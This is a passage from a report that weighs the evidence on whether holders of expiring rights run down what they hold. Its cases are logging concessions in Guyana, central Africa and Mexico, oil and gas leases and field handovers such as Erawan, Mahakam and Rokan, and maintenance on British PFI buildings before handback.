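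Liu and colleagues tracked 30-by-30-metre patches of Guyana's state-owned forest from 1990 to 2020. They compared patches inside logging concessions with patches of unallocated state forest with similar elevation, slope, climate and distances from main roads, rivers, ports and settlements. In concessions with no overlapping mining rights, the odds of deforestation were 33.5% higher than in the unallocated forest, and the odds of degradation were 8.9% higher. The baseline was very low, with about 0.06% of the unallocated forest lost or degraded each year.

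They then separated the two-year permits from the 25-year agreements. The percentages below come from converting their coefficients into odds. The last two rows compare the years after the government issued the right with the years before.

| Land with logging rights only | Two-year permits | 25-year agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of deforestation, compared with unallocated forest | 63% higher | 27% lower |
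| Odds of degradation, compared with unallocated forest | 30% higher | 40% lower |
| Change in odds of deforestation after issue | 30% lower | Nearly 6 times as high |
| Change in odds of degradation after issue | 16% lower | 47% higher |

The first two rows look like good evidence for Repetto and Gillis, but the last two count against them. Liu and colleagues suggest that holders with little time may cut up to the legal limit to make the most of it. However, land that came under a 25-year agreement had lost very little forest beforehand, and lost much more once the agreement began. This suggests that the long agreements went to forest that was already safe.

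Location is a likely explanation. Two-year permits each cover less than about 8,000 hectares, usually closer to settlements and harbours, while 25-year agreements each cover more than 24,000 hectares. Matching should remove part of this difference, but it accounted only for main roads, and the permit areas also have better access to minor roads.

The comparison of land before and after a right was issued is also weak, because Liu and colleagues knew only when the current right began and assumed that no earlier one had covered the same land. That assumption must often be wrong for two-year permits. If a holder's 2014 permit followed several others, the "before" period would include years of logging, and the permit would seem to have reduced the damage. So the apparent improvement after a two-year permit deserves little weight, and the good record of the 25-year agreements may be due more to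 their location than their length.

### Management plans in central Africa

Companies in the Congo Basin can hold concessions for so long that expiry is often far off. Tritsch and colleagues studied whether having a forest-management plan, rather than the length of the concession, affects deforestation. A plan divides the concession into zones for timber, conservation and local communities, and sets out which part the company will log each year. The law requires a plan, but many companies had none. By 2010, the authorities had approved plans for almost a third of the concessions studied.

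The researchers compared concessions with a plan to similar concessions without one in Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Gabon and the Central African Republic. They used maps for 1990 to 2000 to correct for differences that existed before the plans. Between 2000 and 2010, deforestation was 74% lower in the concessions with plans. The reduction took at least five years to appear and was greatest near settlements and recently cleared land.

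A company that prepares a plan may also be better funded or more careful in ways the matching did not account for. The companies write their own plans, and Tritsch and colleagues caution that official approval does not guarantee that a plan is good or that the company follows it. They also cite Brandt and colleagues (2016), who found more deforestation in Congolese concessions with plans than in similar ones without. That study covered only six concessions with plans, so the four-country result probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

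The study did not examine short logging rights, but given the five-year delay, a two-year permit would expire before a plan of this kind began to reduce deforestation.

The Democratic Republic of Congo introduced management plans later, and the results there have been less encouraging. In *Impact of industrial logging concession on deforestation and forest degradation*, Colas Chervier and colleagues (2024) examined concession contracts that the government signed in 2011 and 2014. According to CIFOR-ICRAF, the forestry research institute behind the work, they compared 55 concessions with outside forest at similar distances from roads and villages and without mining rights or protected status. They found no significant difference in how forest loss changed between the two groups, even where the authorities had accepted a management plan.

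Chervier and colleagues compared concessions with land that had no logging company, whereas Tritsch and colleagues, who studied the neighbouring countries, compared concessions with one another. Many of the 55 concessions were also inactive, and Chervier and colleagues say researchers should look again once companies have fully carried out their plans.

*New research finds that most industrial logging in the DRC is illegal* (Rainforest Foundation UK, 2025) reports on a legal review of 82 concessions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of which did not comply with the law. The foundation campaigns against industrial logging there and helped carry out the review, and a breach of the law need not involve damage to the forest. Still, if this many holders are breaking the rules, an accepted plan is poor evidence of how a concession is actually logged.

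### Short permits on community land in Mexico

In Mexico, logging permits are short, but the landholders stay when the permits expire. Thousands of rural communities control their own forests and need a government permit to sell timber. In *Use Forests or Lose Them?*, Blackman and Villalobos (2021) compared yearly losses of tree cover from 2001 to 2012 in communities that received permits and similar communities that did not. The 673 first permits in their sample lasted 9.2 years on average.

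The permits had no large, systematic effect on tree cover. Some groups of communities lost slightly more forest and others slightly less, depending partly on poverty and the land's value for other uses.

When a permit expires, the community keeps the forest and can apply for another, so there is no handback. These permits are therefore a poor test of what a departing holder would do, but they show why the length of a permit is an unreliable guide to how far ahead its holder plans. A permanent landholder with a ten-year permit is in a different position from a company that will leave when its ten-year concession ends. The result also provides little evidence about careless felling, because more than three-quarters of the communities in the sample relied only on selective cutting, which can damage many trees without producing the kind of loss that Blackman and Villalobos measured.

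### Damage by loggers and clearing by others

People other than the holder may cause deforestation inside a concession. Selective logging clears some land for roads and log yards, but most of the forest remains standing unless someone else removes it. Farmers, hunters, miners and illegal loggers can use the logging roads to enter forest they could not reach before. The holder is indirectly responsible for this if it could have closed the road.

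The two kinds of harm require different evidence. To judge the holder's own work, researchers need to count the trees that a logging crew broke or killed. Othman and Abdul Ghani cite work in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, where supervisors made crews follow guidelines and cut only marked trees. The share of small and medium-sized trees that died dropped from 41% to 15%, and the share of ground with disturbed soil dropped from 17% to 7%. This did not require a longer concession, though some of the improvement must have come from the crews taking about a third less timber.

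Clearing by outsiders depends more on who controls access. Tritsch and colleagues think that management plans reduced deforestation partly because companies closed old logging roads, which kept out people who would have cleared land for crops or cut timber illegally. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, CIFOR-ICRAF reports that forest near settlements was as much at risk inside the concessions as outside them. It infers that companies had failed to keep out informal farmers, loggers and miners. Moving timber from the interior to a seaport is expensive, and a company that earns little from a concession has little reason to pay to guard it.

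A holder near expiry would have just as little reason to close its logging roads. It could obey every rule on felling and still, by leaving the roads open, expose the forest to clearing. Most of the loss would then appear on satellite images after the holder had left.

In Guyana, gold mining by outsiders can outweigh any effect of the logging right on deforestation. The government often grants mining rights over land that already has a logging concession, and the logging company can't stop a miner with a legal right to dig from removing trees, however long its own term. Where the two rights overlapped, the odds of deforestation were about 2.5 times as high as in unallocated forest if the logger held a two-year permit, and 2.3 times as high if it held a 25-year agreement. The gap between short and long logging rights, which was wide on land without mining, almost disappeared.

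### The missing comparison by years remaining

None of these satellite studies tests whether forest loss rises as a concession nears its end. Tritsch and colleagues tested the effect of management plans. The studies of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mexico tested whether the presence of a logging right affects forest loss, and Liu and colleagues compared rights of different lengths. The tree counts in Terengganu compared kinds of holder but did not record how long each long-term concession had left.

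Comparisons of short and long concessions give some evidence of how holders behave near expiry, because the holder of a two-year permit is never far from it. But a holder who has renewed the permit five times and expects to do so again may look further ahead than a company in the last year of a 25-year agreement. Liu and colleagues cite research by Gaveau and colleagues (2013) in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, as evidence that concessions reduce forest loss when the logging right continues over time. Whether a right continues is more relevant here than its original length, but this evidence still does not show what holders do in their final years.

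Guyana could provide a better test. The government issued several 25-year agreements in 1990 and did not renew them in 2015. If their holders rushed to take what was left, forest loss on that land should have risen in the last few years of the term. But from 2010 to 2015 Norway was paying Guyana to limit deforestation, and loss on logging concessions declined. A study would therefore have to compare the expiring concessions with those whose 25-year agreements started later and still had years left, since their holders worked under the same national programme but did not have to hand back their land in 2015.

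## What do oil and gas companies do as their leases run out?

Drilling records allow a comparison by years left on the lease or contract, which the forest studies lacked. The records show when a company started each well, and the lease or contract states when the company's rights end. As that date approaches, the company's behavior depends largely on whether drilling can keep those rights from expiring.

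In the United States, companies often lease drilling rights from private landowners. The lease sets a primary term, typically three to ten years, in which the company must drill at least one producing well. If it does, the lease continues for as long as the well produces. Otherwise, the lease ends and the landowner can sign with someone else. This resembles conditional renewal with a single, easily checked standard, and it gives the company a reason to drill early.

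Many governments sign contracts that end on a fixed date, regardless of how many wells the company has drilled. A well started in the last year or two of the contract may not recover its cost until after the company has left, so drilling should slow as the date approaches.

### Drilling to keep a lease in Louisiana

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in Louisiana. Regulators there divide the land into units of about a square mile. One producing well keeps every current lease in its unit in force, and the company can then drill more wells in the unit with no deadline.

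The data cover 1,226 units. About 92% of the leases had a three-year primary term, and 78% let the company buy an extension, nearly always of two years. Companies drilled in 712 of the units, and the first wells were bunched in the months just before the first lease in the unit expired. A second bunch came two years later, when the extensions ran out. Where the first lease to expire had an extension clause, the first bunch was smaller and the second larger. Changes in the gas price are unlikely to explain that pattern. The price and the number of new leases both peaked in early 2008, but drilling peaked about two years later.

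In 74% of the drilled units, the company drilled only one well, which suggests that it mainly wanted to hold the land. These wells had normal output, but many were poor investments. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated the profit on the first well in each of 73 units. Wells drilled when no land was about to drop out of the lease earned $1.18 million on average. The average fell to $0.24 million for wells drilled when more than 10% of the unit's land was about to drop out, and 37% of those wells lost money.

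The leases also charge a royalty, a share of revenue that the company pays to the landowner. The royalty delays drilling, so early drilling of this kind is not necessarily over-extraction. Suppose a well costs $10 million and its gas is worth $12 million. A landowner who drilled it would gain $2 million. A company paying a 25% royalty would keep only $9 million of the revenue and lose $1 million, so it waits for a better price. A deadline can push it to drill anyway if it expects later wells on the same land to earn more than $1 million in today's money.

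Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated both effects for a unit of average quality. The last column gives the combined after-tax value to the company and the landowner.

| Lease terms | Chance of a first well within five years | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 30% | $2.60 million |
| 25% royalty, no deadline | 8% | $1.71 million |
| No royalty, five-year deadline | 90% | $2.14 million |
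| 25% royalty, five-year deadline | 25% | $1.76 million |

The first row shows what a permanent owner would do. A deadline alone causes far too much early drilling, but combined with the royalty it brings the chance of drilling close to the owner's level. Averaged over good and bad land, adding the deadline to the royalty raises the combined value by 1.5%, which recovers only 7.3% of the value lost to the royalty. The deadline hastens only the first well. It also doesn't stop the royalty from leading companies to use less water and sand to fracture the rock, which reduces the gas they get from each well. In a version of the model closer to conventional drilling, with one well per lease and no choice about water, the deadline recovers 42.6% of the loss.

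In the main model, a five-year deadline slightly lowers the landowner's own revenue, from $2.39 million to $2.31 million. Companies will pay less at signing for a lease they may lose, and fewer of them accept the landowner's offer (39% instead of 48%). Once Herrnstadt and colleagues allow for these refusals, the combined value falls too. The deadline raises the landowner's revenue only in the version with one well and no choice about water, from $1.14 million to $1.15 million. In that version, the benefit rises from 0.7% to 6.6% if the landowner dislikes having the land tied up enough to count it as a cost of $100,000 a year.

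The bunching is much firmer evidence than these values, which depend on a model of what companies would have done under hypothetical leases. Some large landowners in other states have kept the deadline but added clauses that limit how much land one well can hold.

### Chevron's last years at Erawan

Erawan is a group of gas fields in the Gulf of Thailand that began production in 1981. The American company Chevron ran it under a concession due to end in April 2022. In December 2018 the government awarded the next contract to PTTEP, a state-backed Thai company, so Chevron knew more than three years in advance that it would have to leave.

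The gas lies in many small pockets that empty quickly, and the operator has to drill hundreds of wells a year to maintain output, according to the trade news outlet Energy Voice. Quick depletion should make the incentive problem milder, because a well that produces most of its gas in a year or two is worth drilling until fairly late in the term. It also means output drops soon after drilling slows.

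Chevron's fact sheets give a running total of wells for all its Thai fields, not just Erawan. The table draws on the 2019 and 2020 editions of Chevron's *Factsheet*, the April and August 2021 editions of *Upstream business in Thailand*, and the 2024 and 2025 fact sheets.

| Period | Wells drilled | Wells per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 – April 2020 | 118 | 15 |
| May 2020 – March 2021 | 75 | 7 |
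| April – July 2021 | 17 | 4 |
| August 2021 – December 2024 | 309 | 8 |
| January – August 2025 | 77 | 10 |

Chevron kept investing after it lost the auction, going from 283 wellhead platforms in Thailand in August 2019 to 298 in April 2020. Drilling then slowed, and by the summer of 2021 it was at less than a third of the earlier rate. It picked up again after the handover, even though Chevron then had fewer fields. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but we can't tell from the totals how many of the wells Chevron didn't drill would have been at Erawan.

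Gas output at Erawan fell from about 1,200 million cubic feet a day in 2020 to 376 million on 24 April 2022, the day of the handover, according to Energy Voice and PTTEP (2022). In 2021 PTTEP had still expected 500 to 600 million.

### The dispute over access

PTTEP had planned to make up for the lack of drilling by starting work before the handover. Chevron let it in to do surveys under a 2019 agreement. But PTTEP also wanted to install eight wellhead platforms, and Energy Voice reported that Chevron did not allow this.

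At the same time, Chevron and the Thai government were in arbitration over who should pay to remove the old platforms and pipes. The government's Department of Mineral Fuels negotiated a second access agreement. The Nation's *Erawan, Bongkot gas fields handed over to PTTEP ED without a glitch* dates the agreement to 20 December 2021, four months before the handover. PTTEP says this was about two years behind its plan.

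Chevron maintained that it was "under no obligation to permit early access" and had often gone further than the concession required. Energy Voice agrees that the contract did not require early access. If so, the problem was a gap in the contract. Chevron could refuse access without losing anything while it was arguing with the government about a large bill, although nothing Chevron has published links the two.

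After the handover, PTTEP expected output to drop further, to between 250 and 300 million cubic feet a day. It planned to reach 800 million, the minimum in its contract, by April 2024, with eight new platforms and 235 wells. It reached that level on 20 March 2024, according to PTTEP (2024), after installing 12 platforms and drilling more than 300 wells. The recovery took 23 months and brought output back to about two-thirds of its 2020 level.

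Thailand's total gas and oil production fell by 20% in 2022, mainly because of the Erawan field, according to S&P Global (2023). PTTEP tried to get another 200 to 250 million cubic feet a day from other fields, and the country needed to import more gas. But most of the gas Chevron had not extracted was still in the ground. Unlike a logger who fells trees too early, a gas company that stops drilling mainly delays production. Some gas may be harder to recover, because reservoir pressure can drop when drilling slows.

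### Expiry, geology, prices and the dispute

Natural decline explains why output at Erawan fell so fast once drilling slowed, but not why drilling slowed. The recovery in output under PTTEP shows that the field was not exhausted. It is weaker evidence that the undrilled wells would have been profitable, because PTTEP had to meet its contractual minimum whether or not each well made money.

Prices may have mattered too. Drilling slowed in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was cutting demand for energy. Bangkok Post's *40 years of Erawan driving Thailand's progress and future*, an account favourable to Chevron, calls output from the field "highly price sensitive". But drilling slowed further in 2021, when Energy Voice was reporting high prices for imported gas. The price Chevron received under its Thai contracts may not have risen as much as the import price.

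The nearby Bongkot field's old concession ended at the same time as Erawan's, but its operator, PTTEP, had won the next contract. At the handover, PTTEP expected Bongkot to produce 700 million cubic feet a day as planned, and hoped to get another 125 million a day from it to help cover the shortfall at Erawan. Both fields faced the same market, so the difference suggests that the change of operator caused Erawan's shortfall. The comparison is imperfect, though. According to JPT's *PTTEP 2025 capex targets upstream gas, LNG projects*, the late start at Erawan delayed work at Bongkot until 2023, and Argus Media's figures show that Bongkot's output also rose sharply that year.

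The dispute over removal costs and access kept PTTEP from drilling in Chevron's place. Chevron, however, had access to the field throughout and could have drilled more wells if it had expected them to be profitable. The approaching expiry is therefore the most likely reason Chevron drilled less.

### Mahakam, where the next operator paid for wells

The French company Total and its Japanese partner Inpex had run Indonesia's Mahakam gas block for five decades when their contract ended on 31 December 2017. The state company Pertamina was to replace them. Total cut its investment beforehand. It told Indonesia Investments that it preferred not to drill when oil cost less than $70 a barrel, and that the cut had nothing to do with the takeover.

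Oil stayed below $70 throughout 2016 and 2017, which would discourage any operator, but Pertamina was still willing to pay for wells. In March 2017 the companies signed bridging and funding agreements that allowed Pertamina to drill before it took over, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). Kompas' *Pertamina Takes Over Mahakam Block* (2018) reports that Pertamina had planned 19 wells for about $180 million and ended up with 15 for about $150 million. Unlike Total, Pertamina would own what these wells produced after 2017. As a state company, it may also have cared more about national supply than about profit.

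Gas output still fell by 26% in eighteen months, from 1,747 million cubic feet a day in June 2016 (The Jakarta Post, *Smooth transfer sought in Mahakam block operation*, 2016) to 1,286 million at the end of 2017. Much of that was natural decline. Pertamina forecast that without further work, gas output would drop by about 31% in 2018 and oil output by half, according to Hart Energy's *Pertamina signals Total, Inpex role Mahakam*. Pertamina planned to drill 70 wells that year, so the 15 drilled in 2017 were probably fewer than a holder with many years left on its contract would have chosen.

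### Rokan, where Chevron kept drilling

Chevron's contract for the Rokan oil block on the Indonesian island of Sumatra ended in August 2021, and Pertamina also took over that block. The block produced 207,148 barrels a day in the first half of 2018. Pertamina had estimated that output would drop to 140,000 barrels a day in 2021 unless someone drilled before the handover, according to AOG Digital's *Indonesia's Pertamina Expects up to 180,000 bpd from Rokan Block*.

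In September 2020 the Indonesian regulator and Chevron signed an agreement that Pertamina described as guaranteeing Chevron's investment at the end of the contract. Chevron then drilled 103 wells before it left. At the end of July 2021 the Rokan block was producing 160,500 barrels a day, according to The Business Post's *Indonesia's Pertamina takes over Rokan block operations from Chevron*. That was about 20,000 more than Pertamina had feared, but less than the 170,000 to 180,000 it had hoped for. Chevron might have drilled some of the wells without the guarantee.

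| | Erawan | Mahakam | Rokan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing operator | Chevron | Total and Inpex | Chevron |
| Arrangement for late wells | None until four months before handover | Pertamina paid for 15 | Chevron drilled 103 with its investment guaranteed |
| Fall in output before handover | 69% in about two years | 26% in 18 months | 23% in three years |

Erawan had the weakest arrangement and by far the steepest decline, but its small pockets of gas would have emptied faster than the other fields under any operator. Chevron's drilling is better evidence of the arrangements' effect than the three rates of decline. In 2021 Chevron was preparing to leave both Erawan and Rokan. Its drilling in Thailand dwindled, but at Rokan, where it had the guarantee, it drilled about ten wells a month until it left. Even so, Pertamina planned 161 wells at Rokan for the five months after the handover, three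 times Chevron's pace.

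## Is maintenance deferred before infrastructure is handed back?

Britain's private finance initiative (PFI) gave many companies a reason to postpone repairs to schools and hospitals before handback, but the public bodies waiting to take over the buildings have struggled to find out how many did so. The company that does the repairs often holds most of the information about them. This makes repairs harder to track than oil drilling, where records show how many wells a company starts before its contract ends.

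Governments used PFI widely between 1992 and 2018 to pay for schools, hospitals, roads, prisons and other infrastructure. A public authority, such as a council or a hospital trust, signs a contract with a company that investors have set up solely for that project. The company borrows most of the money, builds the asset and maintains it for 25 to 30 years. The authority pays the company a regular fee, called the unitary charge, which covers the debt, the upkeep and the investors' profit. When the contract ends, the authority usually takes over the asset.

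The PFI fee includes money for repairs, so in principle the buildings should be well kept. Timmins counts the promise of good maintenance among PFI's attractions, because governments of every party tend to cut capital spending when money is tight (*The disorderly return of PFI assets risks disruption to public services*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a London think tank).

### Who gets the unspent maintenance money

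The company must pay running costs first, then lenders, then investors, according to guidance for officials from NISTA (2026), the government's infrastructure authority. It usually also builds up a lifecycle fund, a reserve for replacing roofs, boilers and other large items as they wear out. The company has to cover any shortfall in the fund, and it typically keeps any surplus and pays it to investors.

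A surplus can come from good upkeep, because well-maintained equipment lasts longer, but the company can also create one by patching worn-out equipment until the authority takes it over. Some authorities have complained that companies were "sweating" the assets, or making them last longer than planned.

Suppose a roof is due for replacement five years before handback, and a new one costs £1 million and lasts thirty years. At a 5% discount rate, replacing the roof every thirty years costs a permanent owner the equivalent of about £65,000 a year, so the owner should keep patching the old roof as long as patching costs less. The company compares £1 million with only five years of patching, so it saves money by patching unless that costs more than about £231,000 a year.

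If patching cost £40,000 a year, an owner and the company would both delay replacing the roof. The investors would gain from the delay, but nobody would be neglecting the roof. If patching cost £100,000 a year, an owner would replace the roof, and the company would be running it down by continuing to patch. The lifecycle fund would have a large surplus in both cases.

Companies can start running down an asset well before the final years of the term. According to NISTA's guidance, replacement spending often peaks around years 10 to 15. If a boiler is due for replacement in year 15 but the company can keep it running until year 25, it may never have to buy a new one.

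Lenders provide 75–90% of the finance, and in the early years they make the company more careful. They want the authority to keep paying the unitary charge, so they restrict how the company runs the project and often monitor the lifecycle fund. Their influence weakens as the company repays the debt, which it usually finishes doing two to five years before the contract expires, according to NISTA. The formal survey of the building's condition usually takes place one or two years before expiry, so the lenders have often been repaid by then. Investors are due most of their returns in the later years.

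The authority can reduce the unitary charge when part of the building is unusable or the service is poor. But NISTA notes that even if the company fails every performance measure, the deductions usually total only a small part of the charge. One school's contract manager told government auditors that the authority could not withhold money for unfinished repairs as long as the building stayed open. After expiry, the company pays any remaining cash to its investors and closes, so the authority has little chance of recovering anything. The World Bank's concern about contractors with little of their own money at stake applies strongly to such a company.

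PFI companies also have less to gain from conditional renewal than the harvesters in the fisheries models, because the government stopped offering new PFI contracts in 2018. Some may still get an extension or a contract to keep running the building's services, though not always because they have looked after the building. In one case, the authority would have had to pay the existing company £1 million if it hired another provider after expiry. In another, Transport for London started preparing two years before expiry, as its contract provided, but needed at least three years to arrange a new service, so it gave the existing provider a short-term contract.

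### The National Audit Office survey

The main evidence on what happens at handback is *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The office surveyed the authorities responsible for 107 of England's 571 PFI contracts. Of the 107, 18 had already expired and the rest were due to expire within seven years. The office received 75 replies, 15 of them about expired contracts.

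The results below include the number of authorities behind each percentage, because some of the questions applied to only a few of them.

| Answer | Authorities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the condition of assets they had taken back | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Received, or expected to receive, assets in the condition the contract required or better | 42 of 59 | 71% |
| Received, or expected to receive, assets in worse condition than required | 7 of 59 | 12% |
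| Needed more knowledge of the assets' condition | 41 of 75 | 55% |
| Kept no register of the assets | 40 of 75 | 53% |
| Had, or expected, a formal dispute about handback | 28 of 75 | 37% |
| Of those, cited the amount of repair work | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Of those, cited the cost of repair work | 21 of 28 | 75% |

Assets returned to the public sector in only nine of the 15 expired contracts. Four of the nine authorities were dissatisfied, so PFI does not guarantee a satisfactory handback, but nine responses are too few to estimate how common the problem is. If the nine were a random sample from a large group of contracts, the true share of dissatisfied authorities could plausibly be from 14% to 79%.

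The first contracts to expire include many early ones, which tend to have vaguer terms, so they are not a random sample. The National Audit Office expects many of the difficulties to become less common as later, better-drafted contracts end.

An opinion survey that finds authorities dissatisfied with their buildings doesn't prove that maintenance was deferred. An authority might be unhappy with a building that fully meets a weak contract, or with one that is in better condition than the buildings it maintains itself.

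The 50 authorities still waiting for their assets were more optimistic. At most seven expected a building in worse condition than the contract required. The seven in the table may include some of the four whose assets had already come back. The optimists may have had better contracts, or they may not have looked closely. Their forecasts are weak evidence, because 55% of all respondents wanted to know more about the condition of their assets.

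The replies about routine maintenance are also fairly reassuring. Of the 52 authorities that monitored the company's annual maintenance programme, 39 said the company had completed the scheduled work so far, one said it had not, and 12 didn't know. This is the survey's best evidence against widespread neglect. But the company usually writes the programme, so it could complete every scheduled job and still leave out an expensive replacement that an owner would have made.

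### What authorities can find out

At one PFI hospital, the authority found that the company was spending far less on maintenance than was going into the lifecycle fund. The company might have been skipping work, or it might have needed to do less because it had designed and managed the building well. The authority had too little access to the figures to tell which, or to challenge the company effectively.

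Other authorities had similar trouble. When one tried to commission an independent survey of a school, the company refused to let the surveyors into key areas, saying the survey was not part of the contract. In a prison contract, the company did not provide cost information even though the authority had a right to it. Eight of the 33 authorities whose contracts included a lifecycle fund or something similar had no right to see how the company was using it.

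Of the 47 authorities that had asked the company for information about maintenance or the money reserved for it, 12 (about 26%) said the company had not cooperated. The National Audit Office reports about 20% because it also counts respondents that had never asked.

This does not prove that the companies were hiding anything. A company may refuse to do anything the contract doesn't require, as Chevron did over early access to Erawan, simply because it expects a dispute over money. Some companies disclosed more than they had to. The one that provides office space for TfL, for example, shared its past maintenance spending and its audits of the subcontractor that looked after the building.

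Late inspections make it harder to fix the problems an authority finds. About a third of the authorities expected the final survey to take place in the last twelve months of the contract. If inspectors find then that a hospital needs new ventilation, the two sides may not have time to agree on the work and carry it out before the company leaves.

### Vague standards

Even an authority with full information about an asset needs to know what its contract entitles it to. Around 45% of the contracts in the survey dated from before 1999, when the Treasury first published standard guidance on PFI terms. Twenty of the 75 authorities said their contract did not mention the condition of the assets at expiry. Some of those 20 contracts may not have needed to, because in 16 of the 75 cases the assets were not going to return to the authority.

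Only a third of the authorities thought their contract clearly defined what each side had to do at expiry. Another 41% said it mostly did, so the results are somewhat better than the National Audit Office's headline finding suggests, although a mostly clear contract can still be vague about the most expensive item.

Eight road contracts did not specify how to calculate the remaining life of some assets at handback. If a contract requires a road surface to have ten years of life left, for example, an engineer who assumes light traffic might pass a surface that another engineer, expecting more lorries, would reject. The company has reason to prefer the first engineer, and the authority the second. Highways England, the public company then responsible for major English roads, paid to develop a calculation method and drew up a memorandum in which the PFI companies would agree to use it.

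If a company meets a reasonable reading of an unclear standard, the people who drafted the contract are at least partly to blame for a disappointing handback. But an unclear standard also encourages neglect, because a company that skips a repair is more likely to win a dispute over whether the contract required it.

Most of the disputes in the survey were expected but had not yet happened. Two of the 15 expired contracts had gone through the formal dispute procedure, one over the price of buying the assets and the other over maintenance. In the maintenance dispute, the authority's own survey found that unqualified people had done the work. This is the National Audit Office's most direct example of poor upkeep, but it is a single case, and the finding came from one side of the dispute.

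### Expiries since 2020

The next official check, reported in the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *PFI Expiry Health Check Learnings Report 20/21*, assessed how ready authorities were for expiry, not the condition of their buildings. It covered 52 projects, about 70% of those due to expire between 2021 and 2027. It rated 19 of the 21 projects due to expire before the end of 2024 between amber and red. An unprepared authority is more likely to miss neglected maintenance, but these ratings can't show whether maintenance was neglected.

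Five years after the survey, the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, concluded more firmly in *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) that poor contract management was affecting the quality and condition of PFI assets at handback. It attributed some of the problem to the original assumption that companies would monitor and report on their own performance, which they rarely did. The committee mentioned problems with the condition of schools but did not say in its conclusion how many assets had been returned in poor condition.

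The committee also reported that the Infrastructure and Projects Authority abandoned an evaluation of PFI in 2021 because it could not draw meaningful conclusions from the data. NISTA, which replaced that body in 2025, told the committee that it was collecting more information on asset condition and contract expiry.

NISTA warns in its 2026 guidance that postponing replacements can create a short-term cash surplus, which may help to pay dividends, particularly once the lenders have left. It advises authorities to start planning at least seven years before expiry and to commission an early survey about five years before. The guidance shows that officials take the incentive seriously, but it is not evidence of how often companies defer maintenance.

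*The Latest PFI and PF2 Projects Data* (Couldrey and Patel, 2026) summarises the official figures for 31 March 2025, when 654 projects were in operation and 35% of them were within seven years of expiry. The number of contracts that end each year is uncertain, but the government expected 14 to end in 2025 and the yearly number to peak at 65 in 2036.

*Gearing up for PFI contract expiry* (2026), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives 33 expiries for 2026, while *Moving the PPP conversation from contract expiry to new endeavours*, by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, gives 21. Browne Jacobson took its figure from a list of 714 contracts active on 31 March 2024, but the official data for that date show 665, according to Couldrey, Rhodes and Hasan (2025), so 33 is probably too high. Grant Thornton's figure is also uncertain, because the firm says that official projections showed ten expiries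 in 2025, compared with the 14 in the later data. In *Private Finance Initiative*, Murray (2026) answered a parliamentary question for the Treasury about how many contracts were due to end in each of the next three years. The answer gave no number and said that the Treasury publishes expiry data annually.

Grant Thornton suggests that the great majority of recent expiries were successful, because only one or two made negative headlines in 2025. This is some evidence against frequent disasters, since the sudden closure of a hospital would be news, but it is poor evidence about whether assets were run down. Few newspapers would report that a primary school had been handed back with boilers near the end of their lives, and the school itself might not find out until the boilers failed.

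Newbury College, in the south of England, is an example of what an authority may have to spend to protect itself before handback. Its £10 million campus opened in 2002, and the PFI contract ends in July 2027. Mellor (2026) reports in *Newbury’s PFI quadrupled build cost of campus* that the college faced costs of about £1 million for facilities managers, building surveys and legal advice in the five years before handback. That is a tenth of the campus's build cost, and the college's annual income is £15 million. In 2023 the college's managers were unhappy with the contractor's security, landscaping and cleaning, but the two sides have apparently resolved those complaints. The principal now praises the "exceptional standard" of the buildings. If they turn out to be as good as he says, the checking may have helped, or the company may have maintained them well anyway.

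### Do authorities cause the disputes?

Investors explain the bad feeling at the end of these contracts differently. The Local Government Lawyer's *Warnings issued over “adversarial approach to contract management” ahead of PFI expiry* describes a survey by their trade association, in which many members thought that the public teams managing their contracts had too few resources. The association argued that financial pressure had made authorities more confrontational, and that they were using complicated payment rules to take deductions instead of getting the underlying problems fixed. More than half of the respondents expected the number of expensive disputes to keep growing over the next three years.

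The association also said that contractors were charging more for future work to cover the risk of a dispute, and that the hostility made it hard to recruit and keep staff. About 150 assets worth £6 billion are due to return to the public sector over five years. A company and an authority that no longer trust each other may struggle to keep a hospital running during the handover.

The members have an interest in blaming the authorities, just as the authorities in the National Audit Office survey had an interest in blaming the companies, but the members' account has some independent support. Timmins also describes authorities that were short of money and looked for reasons to make deductions. He cites the White Fraiser report, which two PFI experts wrote for the Infrastructure and Projects Authority. It found that disputes had created a lucrative market for advisers, who made relations worse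 by trying to win each dispute whatever the consequences.

NISTA is less sympathetic to the complaint about deductions. It sees them as part of the price mechanism, not a punishment, and thinks an authority that fails to make them weakens the company's incentive to meet the standard. NISTA seems right about the incentive, since a company that expects leniency will do less, as in the model of Quérou and colleagues.

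Both sides could be partly right. An authority could exaggerate the defects in a building that does need work, and the company could use that as an excuse to do nothing. The number of disputes is therefore a poor measure of neglect. An authority that never inspects its building will have no disputes about repairs, but may get back the most neglected building.

A dispute about who should pay may have little to do with routine maintenance. When Timmins wrote, the courts were considering who was liable for a 2018 fire at London's Whittington Hospital. A ruling on a fire from years earlier would not necessarily show whether the company had been saving money on maintenance before handback.

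Independent surveys are a better way to settle whether maintenance has been deferred, if both sides accept the surveyor. One authority appointed its own surveyor, as its contract allowed, and the company rejected the findings. The authority later thought that appointing the surveyor jointly might have made a dispute less likely.

Authorities also tend to have much less experience of handback than investors. The ten largest investors own more than half of Britain's PFI contracts, while 182 of the 328 authorities have only one, so a typical authority will go through handback once. But an investor with dozens of contracts has a reputation to protect, like the water company with bids pending in ten cities. That reputation may be worth less since the government stopped signing PFI contracts, though ministers are again considering private finance for new projects.

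### Neglect by the public sector

A PFI school in poor condition may still be in better condition than a nearby non-PFI school. Timmins cites an estimate of at least £37 billion for overdue maintenance across hospitals, schools, courts, prisons and roads, which are only part of the public sector. Schools account for £11 billion of it and the National Health Service for £10 billion. One authority in the National Audit Office report had a backlog of about £90 million in its non-PFI schools alone. In 2015–16 and 2016–17, the Treasury let the health service move more than £1 billion from capital investment to day-to-day spending.

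The authority has to keep paying the unitary charge even when budgets are tight, which protects PFI buildings from some of this pressure. A PFI building may therefore compare well with ordinary public buildings and still be run down.

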